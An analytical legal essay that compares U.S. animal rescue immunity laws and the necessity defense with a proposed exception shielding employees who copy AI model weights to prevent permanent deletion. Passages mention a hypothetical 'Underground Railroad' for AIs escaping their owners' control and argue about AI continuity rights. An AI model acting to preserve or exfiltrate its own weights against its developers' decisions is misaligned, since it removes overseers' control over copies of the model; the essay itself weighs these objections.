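# Animal Rescue Immunity Laws as a Model for Protecting People Who Save AI Model Weights

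## Rescue exceptions and the case for extending them to AI models

A rescue exception frees a person from liability for an otherwise unlawful act if they acted to save a being in danger and met stated conditions. The most familiar examples in the United States are state vehicle rescue laws, which protect people who enter a car to remove an animal in danger. Tennessee passed the first one for dogs in hot cars in 2015. About 15 states now protect private rescuers, many of them only from civil suits, according to Pallotta's *Indiana Expands Emergency Rescue Law and Modernizes Animal Cruelty Standards*. Activists want the same protection for people who take suffering animals from farms and laboratories, but appellate courts have so far given them little. A newer idea, which has barely appeared in print, would extend the exception to people who copy an AI model to prevent its permanent deletion.

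A bystander in a parking lot sees a dog collapsing in a locked car, breaks the window and lifts the dog out. Without a rescue exception, the owner can sue her for the cost of the window, and a prosecutor can charge her with damaging the car. Because the dog is also the owner's property, she could also be charged with theft for carrying it away.

Her counterpart is an employee of an AI company who learns that the company will erase the last copy of an old model on Friday. He copies the files to a drive and takes it home. He has very likely broken his confidentiality agreement, the company could sue him for taking a trade secret, and a prosecutor might charge him under trade-secret or computer-crime statutes. Copyright may matter less. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that it may not cover model weights, because no human writes them directly.

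### What the employee is trying to save

Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with the code that runs them, make up a trained AI model. They are stored in files, which anyone with access can copy. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of California's law on frontier developers, defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training". The law also requires large developers to publish how they guard unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by internal parties, such as employees, as well as external ones.

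Retirement means withdrawing a model from use, though its weights may still be stored. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company had already promised, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The reason for retirement is the cost of keeping many models available to the public, which grows roughly in line with their number. Storing the files costs little by comparison.

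Permanent deletion is the destruction of the last recoverable copy. A company might do this to clear old storage, or because it has gone out of business. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, points out that a promise to preserve models for the lifetime of a company protects them only as long as the company survives, and suggests arranging for others to take over their preservation. Deletion may also be legally required. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in the *North Carolina Law Review*, traces how it emerged as a legal remedy. The employee's situation on Friday is therefore improbable at Anthropic today, and easier to imagine at a bankrupt start-up or a firm that has promised nothing.

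A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Most people would count the dog as one. Nobody knows whether any AI model is one, and the legal-affairs site Lawfare describes Anthropic as "deeply uncertain" about Claude.

### Immunity, defenses and necessity

Immunity bars a lawsuit or prosecution, or a finding of liability in one, if the rescuer meets its conditions. An affirmative defense is a reason for escaping liability that the defendant must raise and support after being sued or charged. In *Intervention for Animals*, the slides for a 2023 talk, David Rosengard, a managing attorney at the advocacy group Animal Legal Defense Fund, writes that a liability shield defines the terms on which a rescue is not presumptively wrongful, while a defense is an attempt to overcome the presumption that the act was wrong.

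The necessity defense is a general affirmative defense for someone who broke the law because it was the only reasonable way to prevent a greater, imminent harm. Rosengard classifies it as a "justification" and lists three elements: a sincere belief in imminent danger, a harm done that is smaller than the harm prevented, and no less harmful alternative. Judges compare the harms as a matter of law, and two cases on Rosengard's slides show how strict they can be. The defendant in *City of Wichita v. Tilson* (Kansas, 1993) had blocked the entrance to an abortion clinic, and the defendant in *Hill v. State* (Florida, 1996) had killed an abortion doctor. Both courts refused the defense because abortion was legal, and a lawful act did not count as a harm that anyone could break the law to stop.

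Under that reasoning, the employee would probably lose. A company that erases its own files ordinarily breaks no law, so a court would have no recognized harm to weigh against the copying.

### Five routes, and what a statute adds

Rosengard identifies five legal routes for emergency animal rescue: prosecutors' discretion, exceptions to search and seizure rules, statutes, affirmative defenses, and jury nullification. They differ mainly in who decides whether the rescuer is protected and when the rescuer learns the decision.

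The simplest protection is discretion, where the prosecutor files no charge and the car's owner does not sue. The American Bar Association's standards, which Rosengard cites, let prosecutors consider the harm done, a prosecution's effect on public welfare, and whether other remedies would serve the public's interest. Most people who break a car window to save a dog can probably count on some goodwill, but an employee who took model weights to save them would depend on the goodwill of the company that owns them.

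The search and seizure exceptions let officials enter property or seize animals without a warrant. In *State v. Fessenden*, the Oregon Court of Appeals allowed this in 2013 where an animal faced imminent serious injury or death, unless someone was inflicting the harm lawfully. The Oregon Supreme Court allowed it in 2014 for animals that are victims of crime. Other states' rules vary, and none of these exceptions covers private people. Officers may step in because someone is mistreating the animal illegally, so lawfulness matters here as it did in the abortion cases.

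Affirmative defenses are the main hope of people who practice open rescue, which means entering a farm or laboratory without permission, usually without hiding one's identity, to document conditions and remove animals. Rosengard lists several problems with relying on these defenses. A judge may refuse to let the defendant raise one. The defense may defeat a trespass charge but not a larceny charge. Useful precedents mostly come from appeals, so a defendant must first be convicted, and even a precedent does not make that kind of rescue presumptively lawful. Jury nullification, in which jurors acquit although the prosecution has proved every element of the crime and the defendant has no legal defense, brings protection no sooner, and the verdict does not bind the next jury.

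Of the five, only a statute lets a private rescuer know in advance whether she will be liable. The bystander can know before she picks up a rock that she will owe nothing if the dog is in real danger and she follows a short list of steps.

Indiana offers some evidence that this matters. Under its 2017 law, a rescuer had to pay half the cost of repairing the car. Pallotta reports that since July 1, 2026, rescuers who meet the conditions have had full civil and criminal immunity. The bill's author, Representative Wendy McNamara, argued that the old rule left people "fearful of doing the right thing". Her argument is plausible, but it is a legislator's reasoning, not a measurement of how many people walked away from a hot car because of the repair cost. An employee who faces a lawsuit over a company's trade secrets has much more to fear than a rescuer who owed half the cost of a car window.

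This certainty helps only people who know the statute exists, and Rosengard asks how well the public and the police are informed. Typical laws also require a good-faith, reasonable belief that the animal is in danger, and a court may still have to judge that belief afterwards. This is rarely hard when a dog is panting in a closed car, but an employee who believes he has found the last copy of a model may have no way to check.

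### The argument for extension

The case for a weights exception has to be put together from the animal statutes and from writing on AI welfare, since no source found makes it step by step. It would run as follows:

1. Some AI models may be moral patients.
2. Permanent deletion may harm them.
3. The law already excuses small property wrongs that people commit to save beings that are themselves property.
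4. The law could therefore excuse a person who copies a model's weights to prevent permanent deletion.

Premise 1, on moral status, does not require AI models to be legal persons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that Anthropic has entertained the idea that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, judge that current systems do not meet the leading criteria for natural personhood, the legal status that humans have. But they also note that many states protect animals as sentient beings without making them persons, and the dog in the car is not a person either. The section on which models would be protected covers the evidence on moral status.

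That section also discusses premise 2, the harm of deletion, which is less certain than it looks. Alexander and Simon support the premise, at least for future AI persons. They distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system while storing its weights and current state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. They compare the suspended system to a person in dreamless sleep, and say that only destruction would violate the right to "continuity of existence" that they imagine for such beings.

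*Model weight preservation*, a blog post of March 2026, compares storing a model's weights to storing a person's DNA. If someone stored your genes and later grew a flourishing human from them, you would not have survived. The post concedes that weights encode a model's psychology, while DNA does not encode a person's, but adds that a perfect double of you in a distant galaxy would not keep you alive either. If the moral patient is one running copy of the model, or a single conversation, an employee who saves the weights to a drive may save nobody. The post also considers the view that copying carries something over because the old copy causes the new one's psychology, but doubts that storing a single copy would do much even then. This problem does not arise for a dog rescued from a car, because it is the same animal before and after the rescue.

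Premise 3, about small property wrongs, is true of the vehicle laws, but it may not hold for copying weights, because a company's secrets may be worth far more than a car window. The section on liability for copying weights covers this question. Another difference is that the dog's owner usually has a legal duty that the rescuer is helping to enforce. The Indiana act that gave rescuers full immunity also raised the offense of leaving a dog or cat in extreme temperatures from neglect, a misdemeanor, to torture, a felony, as Pallotta describes. The research for this comparison found no similar duty toward an AI model. The sections on vehicle laws and on farms and laboratories examine how far rescue protection extends when the owner's conduct is lawful.

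The conclusion is only that the law *could* make such an exception, so someone can accept every premise and still think the exception is a bad idea. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom objects to keeping the weights of a dangerous model even inside the company that made it, and a copy in an employee's apartment is much worse. The draft exception and the section on safeguards have to address this objection. The section on officials and court orders covers whether private rescuers are needed at all.

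### What others have proposed

Nobody appears to have proposed an exception that would free a person from liability for copying weights to save a model. Searches of the web, preprints and the news for this comparison found no bill, article or post proposing one. The searches did not cover databases of pending legislation, so they could have missed a little-noticed state bill. The lack of proposals is not very surprising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that digital people will have no legally protected rights by default, and that "almost nobody has tried thinking through" what protections could look like.

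Alexander and Simon make the nearest legal proposal. They imagine a right that would protect future AI persons from permanent deletion. A system under suspension would get a hearing before a board of humans and AI persons, an agent to speak for it, and later review. The state would carry out these procedures, which would not give a bystander permission to act. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes making deletion a crime and giving an AI ownership of its own weights. This would supply the duty that premise 3 lacks and undercut the company's claim that the employee had taken its property.

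Other texts resemble a rescue exception more in purpose than in legal form. A petition of September 2025, *A Moral Call for AI Welfare & A Right To Exist*, explicitly draws the parallel with animal rights and asks companies to hand retired models to vetted nonprofits and research institutions, which would keep the models running and open to the public rather than just store them. Salon's *Afraid AI will overpower humanity?* (2025) describes a hypothetical digital "Underground Railroad" through which AIs would escape their owners' control. It drafts no legal exception, and it aims to free AIs, whereas a rescue exception would aim only to prevent their erasure. Forethought's *Project Ideas* suggests working out a concrete storage policy for AI companies, including how much they would need to keep and when users' privacy would allow it.

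Whistleblower legislation is the closest thing to a rescue exception for AI models. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, explains that California's existing statute protects only disclosures about violations of law, while the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who reported the deletion of an old model would struggle to qualify under either, since the deletion ordinarily breaks no law and endangers no member of the public. Even a law that protected the report would not permit the employee to take the files. The federal bill would also protect people who report security flaws that could let outsiders steal model weights, so its drafters evidently regarded weights leaving a company as a danger in itself.

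## How a vehicle rescue law works

A vehicle rescue law protects a bystander only if she follows its steps, which make up most of the text. Washington's law is a short, recent example. Under the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1046* (2025), a person who enters a vehicle to remove a pet or a vulnerable person owes nothing for damage to the vehicle if she meets five conditions. Other states add a few more.

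### One rescuer, step by step

Suppose the dog is lying on the back seat of a closed car, panting hard, and does not react when she knocks on the glass. Washington requires a "good faith and reasonable belief" that she has to enter because the animal "is in imminent danger of suffering harm". Good faith means she really believes this, and reasonable means a sensible person who saw what she sees would believe it too. The test excludes a thief who uses a sleeping dog as an excuse, as well as a sincere person who thinks no dog should ever wait in a car. A court would judge her belief by the circumstances she knew about, so the law should still protect her if it turns out that a quiet cooling system was running.

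A rescuer has to meet every condition, so she loses the immunity if her belief was unreasonable or if she skipped any other step. Losing it does not make her guilty of anything. She is in the same position as a rescuer in a state with no vehicle rescue law, who has to hope for goodwill and, failing that, argue necessity in court.

Next she tries the doors, because she must determine that the car is locked or that the dog has no other reasonable way to get out without help. This requirement prevents needless damage, and someone who smashes the window of an unlocked car will probably have to pay for the repair.

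Washington does not require a rescuer to look for the owner, but some states do. *Table of State Laws that Protect Animals Left in Parked Vehicles* (Wisch, 2025) lists this duty for Colorado, Louisiana and Massachusetts, where she might have to ask the nearest shop to read out the license plate. A search can avoid a broken window if someone with the key is nearby, but it takes time. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *An Avoidable Tragedy*, citing the American Veterinary Medical Association, reports that a closed car can reach 89°F in ten minutes when it is 70°F outside, and 114°F in the same time on a hot day. Opening the windows a crack does not remove the danger. The three states require only a reasonable or good-faith effort, which presumably means very little searching if a dog has already collapsed.

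In Washington, the rescuer must ensure that she or someone else notifies the police or calls 911 before she enters the vehicle. If she calls only after the dog is out, she loses her immunity. Calling first gives officers a chance to arrive before she does any damage, with better tools and clearer authority. It also creates a timestamped record that helps distinguish her from a car thief, who is unlikely to want one. Indiana requires only an attempt to reach the authorities, which helps if her phone has no signal. Florida accepts a call immediately after entry.

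A rescuer who has called the authorities does not have to wait for them to arrive before acting. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lombardo signs Reba’s Law on animal cruelty, rescue* (2025) quotes Melissa Hardy, the sponsor of Nevada's law, as saying that people who asked about a dog in a hot car used to be told to call the authorities "and wait for them to show up". Under the new law, they must still call but no longer have to wait.

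The rescuer may use only as much force as she needs to get in and take the dog out, which keeps the rescue from becoming a punishment of the owner. How much force she needs depends partly on the tools she has. When a driver in Fresno, California, accidentally locked her two dogs in a hot car in September 2026, firefighters popped the door open with tools, according to ABC30's *Fresno firefighters rescue dogs accidentally locked inside hot car* (2026). A month earlier, a Colorado deputy smashed a van's window to reach a dog that had been inside for nearly four hours in 83-degree weather, as Williams reported in *Colorado deputy smashes van window to rescue dog locked inside in heat* (2026). A passer-by rarely carries a firefighter's tools, so she will more often have to break glass.

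Read literally, Washington's text would take away all of a rescuer's immunity if she used too much force. If she broke three windows when she needed to break only one, she would lose immunity for all three. Wisconsin's law is more forgiving and, in Wisch's summary, allows as much force as the rescuer reasonably believed necessary.

Once the dog is out, she has to stay with it in a safe place near the car until police, animal control or other responders arrive, so they can question her and judge the dog's condition. Staying also distinguishes her from a thief, who would leave. If she drives the dog home to cool it down, she loses her immunity for breaking the window and is holding someone else's dog. Louisiana, Ohio and Vermont also require a notice on the vehicle with the animal's location. In Louisiana and Ohio, the notice must include her contact details, so she can't rescue the dog anonymously.

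The rescuer's last step is to hand the dog over. California explicitly requires her to turn it over immediately to law enforcement, animal control or another emergency responder. Elsewhere, the duty to stay until responders arrive has much the same effect.

A private person is therefore in charge of the dog only briefly, and in most states officials know from the start. This requires someone to call and someone to take the animal. No public body has that job for AI models, so the employee with the drive would have nobody to hand it to.

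### Seven statutes compared

The table compares the laws of seven states. It is based on Wisch's summaries and, for the liability each law removes, also on the Animal Legal Defense Fund's overview. Both sources condense the statutes, which may contain further conditions.

| State | Danger the rescuer must believe in | When to call | Animals covered | Liability lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent danger of suffering harm | Before entry | Any animal, with an exemption for livestock | Criminal (Penal Code 597.7) and civil, for vehicle damage (Civil Code 43.100) |
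| Florida | Imminent danger of suffering harm | Before entry or immediately after | Household pets, not farm animals | Civil only |
| Colorado | Imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury | Before entry | Dogs and cats | Civil and criminal, for property damage |
| Massachusetts | Imminent danger or harm | Before entry | Any animal | Civil and criminal |
| Louisiana | Imminent danger of death | Before entry | Dogs and cats whose keeping is not purely commercial | Property damage and trespass to the vehicle |
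| Arizona | Imminent danger of physical injury or death | Before entry | Household pets | Civil only |
| Connecticut | Imminent danger of serious bodily injury | Within a reasonable time after entry | "Animal", undefined | Affirmative defense to civil damages and criminal penalties |

The danger column matters most for a dog that is in trouble but still on its feet. In Florida or California, the bystander can probably act once she sees it panting heavily in a hot, closed car. In Louisiana, she must believe that it is about to die, so a careful person will wait until the dog is in worse shape to be confident that the law protects her.

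Arizona and Florida lift only civil liability, so the car's owner cannot recover the cost of the window from the rescuer, but a prosecutor could still charge her with property damage or trespass. For this reason, the Animal Legal Defense Fund advises people to always contact law enforcement first. Kansas, Ohio, Tennessee, Vermont, Washington and Wisconsin also lift only civil liability. The civil protection can itself be narrow. Washington's immunity covers damage to the vehicle, but its text does not mention belongings inside, such as a laptop the rescuer crushes while climbing in.

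The Animal Legal Defense Fund lists Connecticut as a state with both civil and criminal immunity, while Wisch describes its law as providing an affirmative defense. An affirmative defense may protect the rescuer just as surely, but she might have to go to court to use it. Connecticut's timing rule is the most lenient among the seven states, since she can free the animal first and report afterwards. She must also take reasonable steps to look after the animal's health once it is out.

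Most definitions of "animal" depend on why people keep the animal. Florida covers a dog, a cat or another domesticated animal that "may be kept as a household pet", and excludes livestock and other farm animals. Louisiana's wording could exclude puppies that a breeder is driving to market. Connecticut's law does not define "animal", but it applies only to a "passenger motor vehicle", which would seem to leave out a livestock truck. Pallotta objects that cows, pigs and chickens suffer no less than pets in extreme temperatures. She is right, but these legislatures did not choose which animals to cover by how much they suffer. This limit is the first obstacle to efforts to help farmed animals, which the next section covers.

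A vehicle rescue law can protect a rescuer even if the animal's owner has broken no law. Washington's five conditions concern the animal's danger and the rescuer's behavior, and Indiana doesn't require the owner to have broken a law either. The driver in Fresno was no criminal, since she had locked her dogs in by accident and called for help at once. Under wording like Washington's, a bystander could still have freed the dogs. According to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's lists, nine states protect private rescuers but have no specific offense of leaving an animal in a vehicle, though their general cruelty laws may still apply.

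The Nevada Legislature's *2025 Statutes of Nevada* (2025) protects a bystander who reasonably believes that someone has violated the state's ban on leaving a pet in a vehicle under dangerous conditions. The ban does not apply to police animals, so someone who recognizes a police dog in an overheating patrol car has a weaker claim to protection in Nevada than in Washington.

Deleting a model ordinarily breaks no law, so a weights exception worded like Nevada's would protect no one until a legislature restricted deletion itself. An exception worded like Washington's would require only that the legislature recognize deletion as a danger. It would also avoid the obstacle that defeated the necessity defense in the abortion cases, because a legislature can write an exception that applies even when the owner's conduct is lawful.

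### From one state to sixteen

Tennessee's 2015 law covers people who force their way into a vehicle to remove "a minor or an animal". California and Vermont passed their laws in 2016, and Arizona and Indiana in 2017. By 2019, 14 states had such laws, according to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Acts against leaving dogs locked in hot cars* (2019). The group's 2025 overview still lists 14, with a note about Washington's new law.

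Including Washington and Nevada, the number is 16, counting laws passed through 2025. Some sources give a lower number because both states changed their rules in summer 2025. Before then, Washington let only animal control and law enforcement officers break in, and only if nobody nearby had access to the vehicle and would remove the animal immediately, according to a Washington State Legislature summary. Nevada also protected only officials. A 2023 bill to cover bystanders passed the state senate unanimously but died in the other chamber without a committee hearing, according to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Protecting Companion Animals in Hot Cars (Nevada)* (2023). Since June 2025, anyone who meets Nevada's conditions has had civil and criminal immunity. Wisch's table still lists Nevada as protecting only officials and cites a section that the state repealed in 2017.

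The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Maps of States that have Laws to Protect Animals in Parked Cars* also counts 16 states, but the match is partly accidental. Its list omits Nevada and Washington and includes Delaware and Georgia, where, according to the center's own map data, only law enforcement may carry out a rescue.

Even this modest exception meets resistance. Washington's bill passed the House by 60 votes to 36. In Nevada, lawmakers added the bystander section to a wider animal cruelty bill, which missed a deadline and survived only because activists campaigned to revive it. Some senators who opposed that bill said existing penalties were sufficient, but that objection doesn't apply to the bystander section. Kentucky's *House Bill 636* (2026) would give bystanders civil immunity. It went to the House Judiciary Committee on February 20, 2026, and the legislature's record listed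 no further action as of August 19.

Another 14 states let only officials enter a vehicle to rescue an animal: Delaware, Georgia, Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, South Dakota and Virginia. Georgia's law covers law enforcement officers. Maryland adds animal control, public safety workers and fire and rescue volunteers (Connecticut General Assembly, 2015), and Maine includes licensed security guards. In Pennsylvania, officials must try to find the driver and leave a notice with their name, employer and telephone number. Minnesota's officers may use reasonable force to remove a dog, even though the owner's fine is only $25. A bystander in these 14 states can call and wait, but no vehicle rescue law protects her if she breaks the window herself.

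West Virginia and New Jersey punish people who leave an animal in a vehicle under dangerous conditions, but their vehicle provisions don't authorize anyone to enter the vehicle and rescue it. In West Virginia, the owner faces a fine of $300 to $2,000, up to six months in jail, or both. New Jersey's gap is smaller in practice. Wisch notes that a separate law there lets officers enter private property and take an animal that needs immediate help because someone has violated the state's animal-care rules. For that reason, the Animal Legal Defense Fund's later overview lists New Jersey among the states where only officials may rescue an animal. Private rescuers have no statutory protection in either state.

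These groups make up the 32 states that Wisch counts as having a law on animals in parked vehicles. The other 18 have only general rules. In *Lopez v. State*, a Texas case that Wisch describes, a man left his dog in the car on a hot day while he watched a movie, and a court convicted him under the state's cruelty law. A cruelty conviction can punish the owner afterwards, but it does not help a stranger decide whether to break a car window to rescue an animal. Official rescue also has advantages, and the section on officials and court orders considers it for AI models.

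### Who pays for the window

Indiana's change to its law shows how much money immunity can save a rescuer. Under the 2017 law, a rescuer who met all the conditions owed the car's owner half the repair cost, or $300 for a window that cost $600 to repair, unless the owner waived it. Under the Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1165* (2026), a rescuer who does the same on or after July 1, 2026 owes nothing, and the owner bears the full $600. A rescuer who never tried to contact the authorities fails the conditions of both versions and may owe the full $600.

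According to Wisch, no other state had a half-cost rule. The rule applied only to ordinary bystanders. Police officers, firefighters, veterinarians and several other professionals owed nothing if they broke the window while doing their jobs. McNamara, the sponsor, said the rule scared rescuers off, and Pallotta adds that ending it gave people who rescue pets the same protection Indiana already gave people who rescue children from hot cars.

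The older common-law rule, private necessity, is harsher on the rescuer than Indiana's requirement that she pay half. It lets a person use or damage someone else's property to avoid a greater loss, but she must pay for the damage. In the standard example, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship's crew kept the ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves threw it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage. Under this rule, the bystander in the parking lot could break the window but would owe $600.

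The rule makes sense for the ship, because its owner saved his own property at the dock owner's expense. It fits the dog rescue poorly, because the bystander gains nothing and the person who loses a window often gets a living dog back. If anyone should pay for that rescue, it seems better for the dog's owner to pay than the bystander, and full immunity produces that result whenever the same person owns the dog and the car.

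Copying weights falls somewhere between the two cases. The employee also gains nothing, at least if he never uses or sells the copy. But the company no longer wants the model, so it gets back nothing it values, and it now has to worry about a copy it does not control. A legislature writing a weights exception could reasonably make the rescuer pay for some kinds of loss even if it spared him punishment. Indiana's old rule is a precedent for this, though the state abandoned it after nine years.

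Nevada's rule on impounded animals favors the rescuer more than any of the vehicle laws do. If an impounded animal has gone more than 12 hours without necessary food and water, anyone may enter the pound and feed it, as often as necessary. The Nevada code, as reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, protects that person from any lawsuit over the entry and lets her collect the reasonable cost of the food and water from the animal's owner. It does not allow her to take the animal away.

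### How often people use these laws

Good evidence on how often bystanders rescue animals from vehicles is hard to find. Fort Wayne's animal control agency responded to 28 calls about pets in hot vehicles in June 2026, the last month of Indiana's half-cost rule, according to 96.3XKE's *New law takes effect for animal safety* (2026). That is nearly one call a day in a single city, so the situation is common enough to legislate for. But it is unclear from this figure how many of the animals were in real danger, or whether any bystander broke a window.

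Neither Wisch's table nor the Animal Legal Defense Fund's overview reports how often people have used the laws or invoked them dishonestly. The conditions make abuse unattractive, since a person who wants to rob a car gains little from calling the police and waiting beside it. This argument rests on the design of the laws rather than on a record of how they have worked. It also applies poorly to AI, because the contents of a parked car are seldom worth much, while a copy of a valuable model might tempt someone to follow all the required steps dishonestly.

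### The dog still belongs to its owner

Rescuing a dog does not make the rescuer its owner. The laws of Washington, Indiana and Nevada free her from liability for how she got the animal out, but they do not transfer it to her. In Fresno the firefighters returned both dogs to the driver. A California officer who removes an animal must leave a notice with the address where the owner can claim it. In Maine the owner can reclaim the animal after paying for its care.

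Indiana sharpened the boundary between rescue and theft in the same act that gave rescuers full immunity. Stealing an animal used to be a misdemeanor in most cases unless the animal was worth at least $750. Since July 2026, stealing a "domestic animal" has been a felony at any value. Pallotta reads this as a sign that animals now have legal value beyond their market price, though she also points out that the statute lists them next to car parts. Theft requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property's value or use, so the change poses little risk to a rescuer who hands the dog to an officer, but a serious risk to one who decides that the dog deserves a better home.

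The felony also covers animals other than pets. For theft, the act defines domestic animals to include cattle, pigs, sheep, goats and poultry. In Indiana's vehicle law, the same phrase means a household pet and excludes livestock, so a farmer's hen in a hot car does not count as a domestic animal under that law.

An owner can permanently lose an animal only through a separate process. In Nevada, if police lawfully arrest someone for cruelty and the local government impounds the animal, that person has seven days to request a hearing. If the court finds clear and convincing evidence that the person owns the animal and is fit to care for it, they get it back within three days of the order. Otherwise, the court orders its transfer to a rescue organization, a shelter, or another person able to care for it. If nobody requests a hearing, the local government takes ownership. The rescuer never gains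 a claim to the animal by breaking the window, though she might be able to adopt it at the end, like anyone else.

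## Attempts to extend rescue protection to farms and laboratories

A hen dying in a crowded barn may suffer as much as a dog in a hot car, and for much longer. Activists who claim a right to rescue think the law should let anyone remove an animal from serious suffering, wherever its owner keeps it. They cite hot-car laws as proof that legislators already accept the principle. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2025) says these laws "effectively codify a necessity defense" for animals in particular circumstances. The Simple Heart's *A Utah House Member is Attempting to Kill the Right to Rescue*, a post on an activist blog, quotes a turkey farmer who testified at a rescue trial: "There is a difference between stealing and helping someone who's suffering."

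The comparison between the animals is strong, but their situations differ. The dog's owner has usually made a mistake and wants the dog back, whereas the hen's owner put her in the barn on purpose, along with thousands of others in much the same condition. A beagle in a laboratory may be there for a legal experiment that is expected to cause pain. Opening the car also ends the emergency, while taking four hens from a barn leaves the rest inside.

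Activists who take a hen from a farm do not intend to return her, so their claim also includes a right to keep the animal from its owner, which no vehicle rescue law grants.

### Two farms in Sonoma County

The main test of the claim is *People v. Hsiung*, which the California Court of Appeal decided on April 30, 2026 and modified on May 12. Wayne Hsiung, a former corporate lawyer, co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, a network that practices open rescue. The court's opinion, reproduced in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *People v. Hsiung* (2026), describes two incidents.

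The first was at Sunrise Farms, an egg producer with about 800,000 hens. Hsiung and his colleagues began investigating it in July 2016. Hsiung entered several times through unlocked doors and filmed birds that looked sick, injured or unable to move. A veterinarian who saw the footage said it showed severe overcrowding and animals that had trouble reaching food and water. Hadar Aviram, a criminal law professor, gave Hsiung a written opinion that someone who removed sick animals from the farm should be able to argue necessity. The activists also took their evidence to the district attorney and the sheriff, who did nothing.

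On May 29, 2018, the last day of an animal rights conference, Hsiung and several hundred activists went to the farm. Michael Weber, one of its owners, told them to leave and said they were a biosecurity risk to his birds. Hsiung referred him to Aviram's opinion and walked past him. Employees struggled with activists over the door of one barn, and the group then entered another barn and took several chickens. The activists streamed the whole event live.

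The second incident, at Reichardt Duck Farm on June 3, 2019, was more dangerous. Activists took several ducks to a veterinarian, and some activists used bicycle locks to attach themselves by the neck to the processing line. The line unexpectedly started moving, and workers stopped it before anyone was seriously hurt. The incident damaged the line. Hsiung disagreed with lockdowns as a tactic and did not join this one, though he had given the activists legal advice. Officers arrested him outside the farm, where he was leading a vigil.

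Hsiung represented himself at his 2023 trial. The judge ruled that the necessity defense does not cover preventing harm to animals and that, even if it did, a planned action was not a response to an immediate danger. The jury convicted him of conspiracy to trespass, refusing to leave private property, and trespass with intent to interfere with a lawful business. *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026) reports that he served about half of a 90-day sentence.

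### Why necessity failed

Judges developed California's necessity defense, which no statute sets out. A defendant may put it to a jury only after offering substantial evidence on each of six elements. The table compares the evidence Hsiung offered with how the Court of Appeal assessed it.

| Element | Hsiung's evidence | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| He acted to prevent a significant evil | Photographs and video of ongoing harm to animals | No emergency; whether harm to animals can count left open |
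| He had no adequate legal alternative | Dozens of requests to the authorities for help | Doubtful, because he never made a sworn complaint |
| He created no greater danger than he avoided | Biosecurity gear approved by a veterinarian, and training in nonviolence | No separate ruling |
| He believed in good faith that the act was necessary | Opinions from lawyers and veterinarians | No ruling, but relevant to another defense |
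| His belief was objectively reasonable | Several investigations and the same opinions | No separate ruling |
| He did not substantially contribute to the emergency | He had not caused the suffering | No separate ruling |

The planning weakened his case most. California courts require an imminent danger that leaves no reasonable choice but to break the law. Hsiung's group had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian, trained teams and given them biohazard suits, and both incidents coincided with an annual conference. Hsiung himself had said that "these were not hasty decisions". The court quoted a dictionary definition of an emergency as an unforeseen combination of circumstances, and found nothing unforeseen about either farm.

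This makes it hard for a farm rescuer to show both that his belief was reasonable and that he faced an emergency. Consulting the veterinarian and the lawyers helped Hsiung show that his belief was reasonable, but the time it took showed that he was not facing an emergency. An activist who had run into the barn on impulse could more easily have claimed an emergency, but would have had more trouble showing that his belief was reasonable. The bystander at the car doesn't have this problem, because she can see the dog through the window.

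Two older cases that the court discussed suggest that the line is less clear than the dictionary definition implies. In *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), a prisoner escaped to avoid an imminent sexual attack. That court allowed a limited necessity defense if, among other conditions, the prisoner had no time to complain or had a history of futile complaints, and reported to the authorities as soon as she was safe. Hsiung could at least point to futile complaints. In *In re Eichorn* (1998), a homeless man who broke an ordinance by sleeping in a park was entitled to argue necessity because he had nowhere else to sleep. His homelessness was not sudden either, although he needed somewhere to sleep that night.

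Christopher Berry, a lawyer for the Nonhuman Rights Project, which supported Hsiung's appeal, told Roemer that cruelty "does not stop being an emergency simply because it is ongoing". He would recognize an emergency when cruelty persists, every legal option has failed and law enforcement refuses to act. He is right that an animal's pain does not become less urgent with time. But a farm that met his test would meet it every day, so strangers could enter whenever they liked. A vehicle rescue law does not have this effect, because the emergency ends once the dog is out of the car.

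Hsiung might have failed Berry's test anyway, because he had not tried every lawful avenue. Under Penal Code 599a, a person who believes that someone is committing animal cruelty in a particular building, or is about to, can swear a complaint before a magistrate. The law, as the court quotes it, requires the magistrate to immediately issue a warrant for an officer to enter and search the building and arrest anyone violating the cruelty laws. Hsiung had made many reports but, as far as the record showed, no sworn complaint. A complaint might not have led to a search of Sunrise, but for the court it was enough that he had left a legal remedy unused.

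### Self-help on a regulated farm

Hsiung argued that because animal cruelty is a crime in California, preventing it must be a public policy that can support a necessity defense. The court accepted that cruelty is against public policy but doubted that this permits "self-help" on someone else's property, particularly on a commercial farm, where separate regulations apply. As an example, it cited a disease-control rule that forbids removing livestock from slaughterhouse pens without a permit, except into the slaughterhouse.

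Laying barns and slaughterhouse pens differ, so the example does not settle much, but it supports Weber's objection as it applies to entering barns. Farmers have good reason to keep strangers away from their flocks, and the legislature has already made rules about moving farm animals. The activists said that everyone who entered a barn wore suitable protective gear, but the court did not decide whether this was enough. A statute that left the question to each rescuer's judgment would be hard to defend to a farmer with 800,000 birds.

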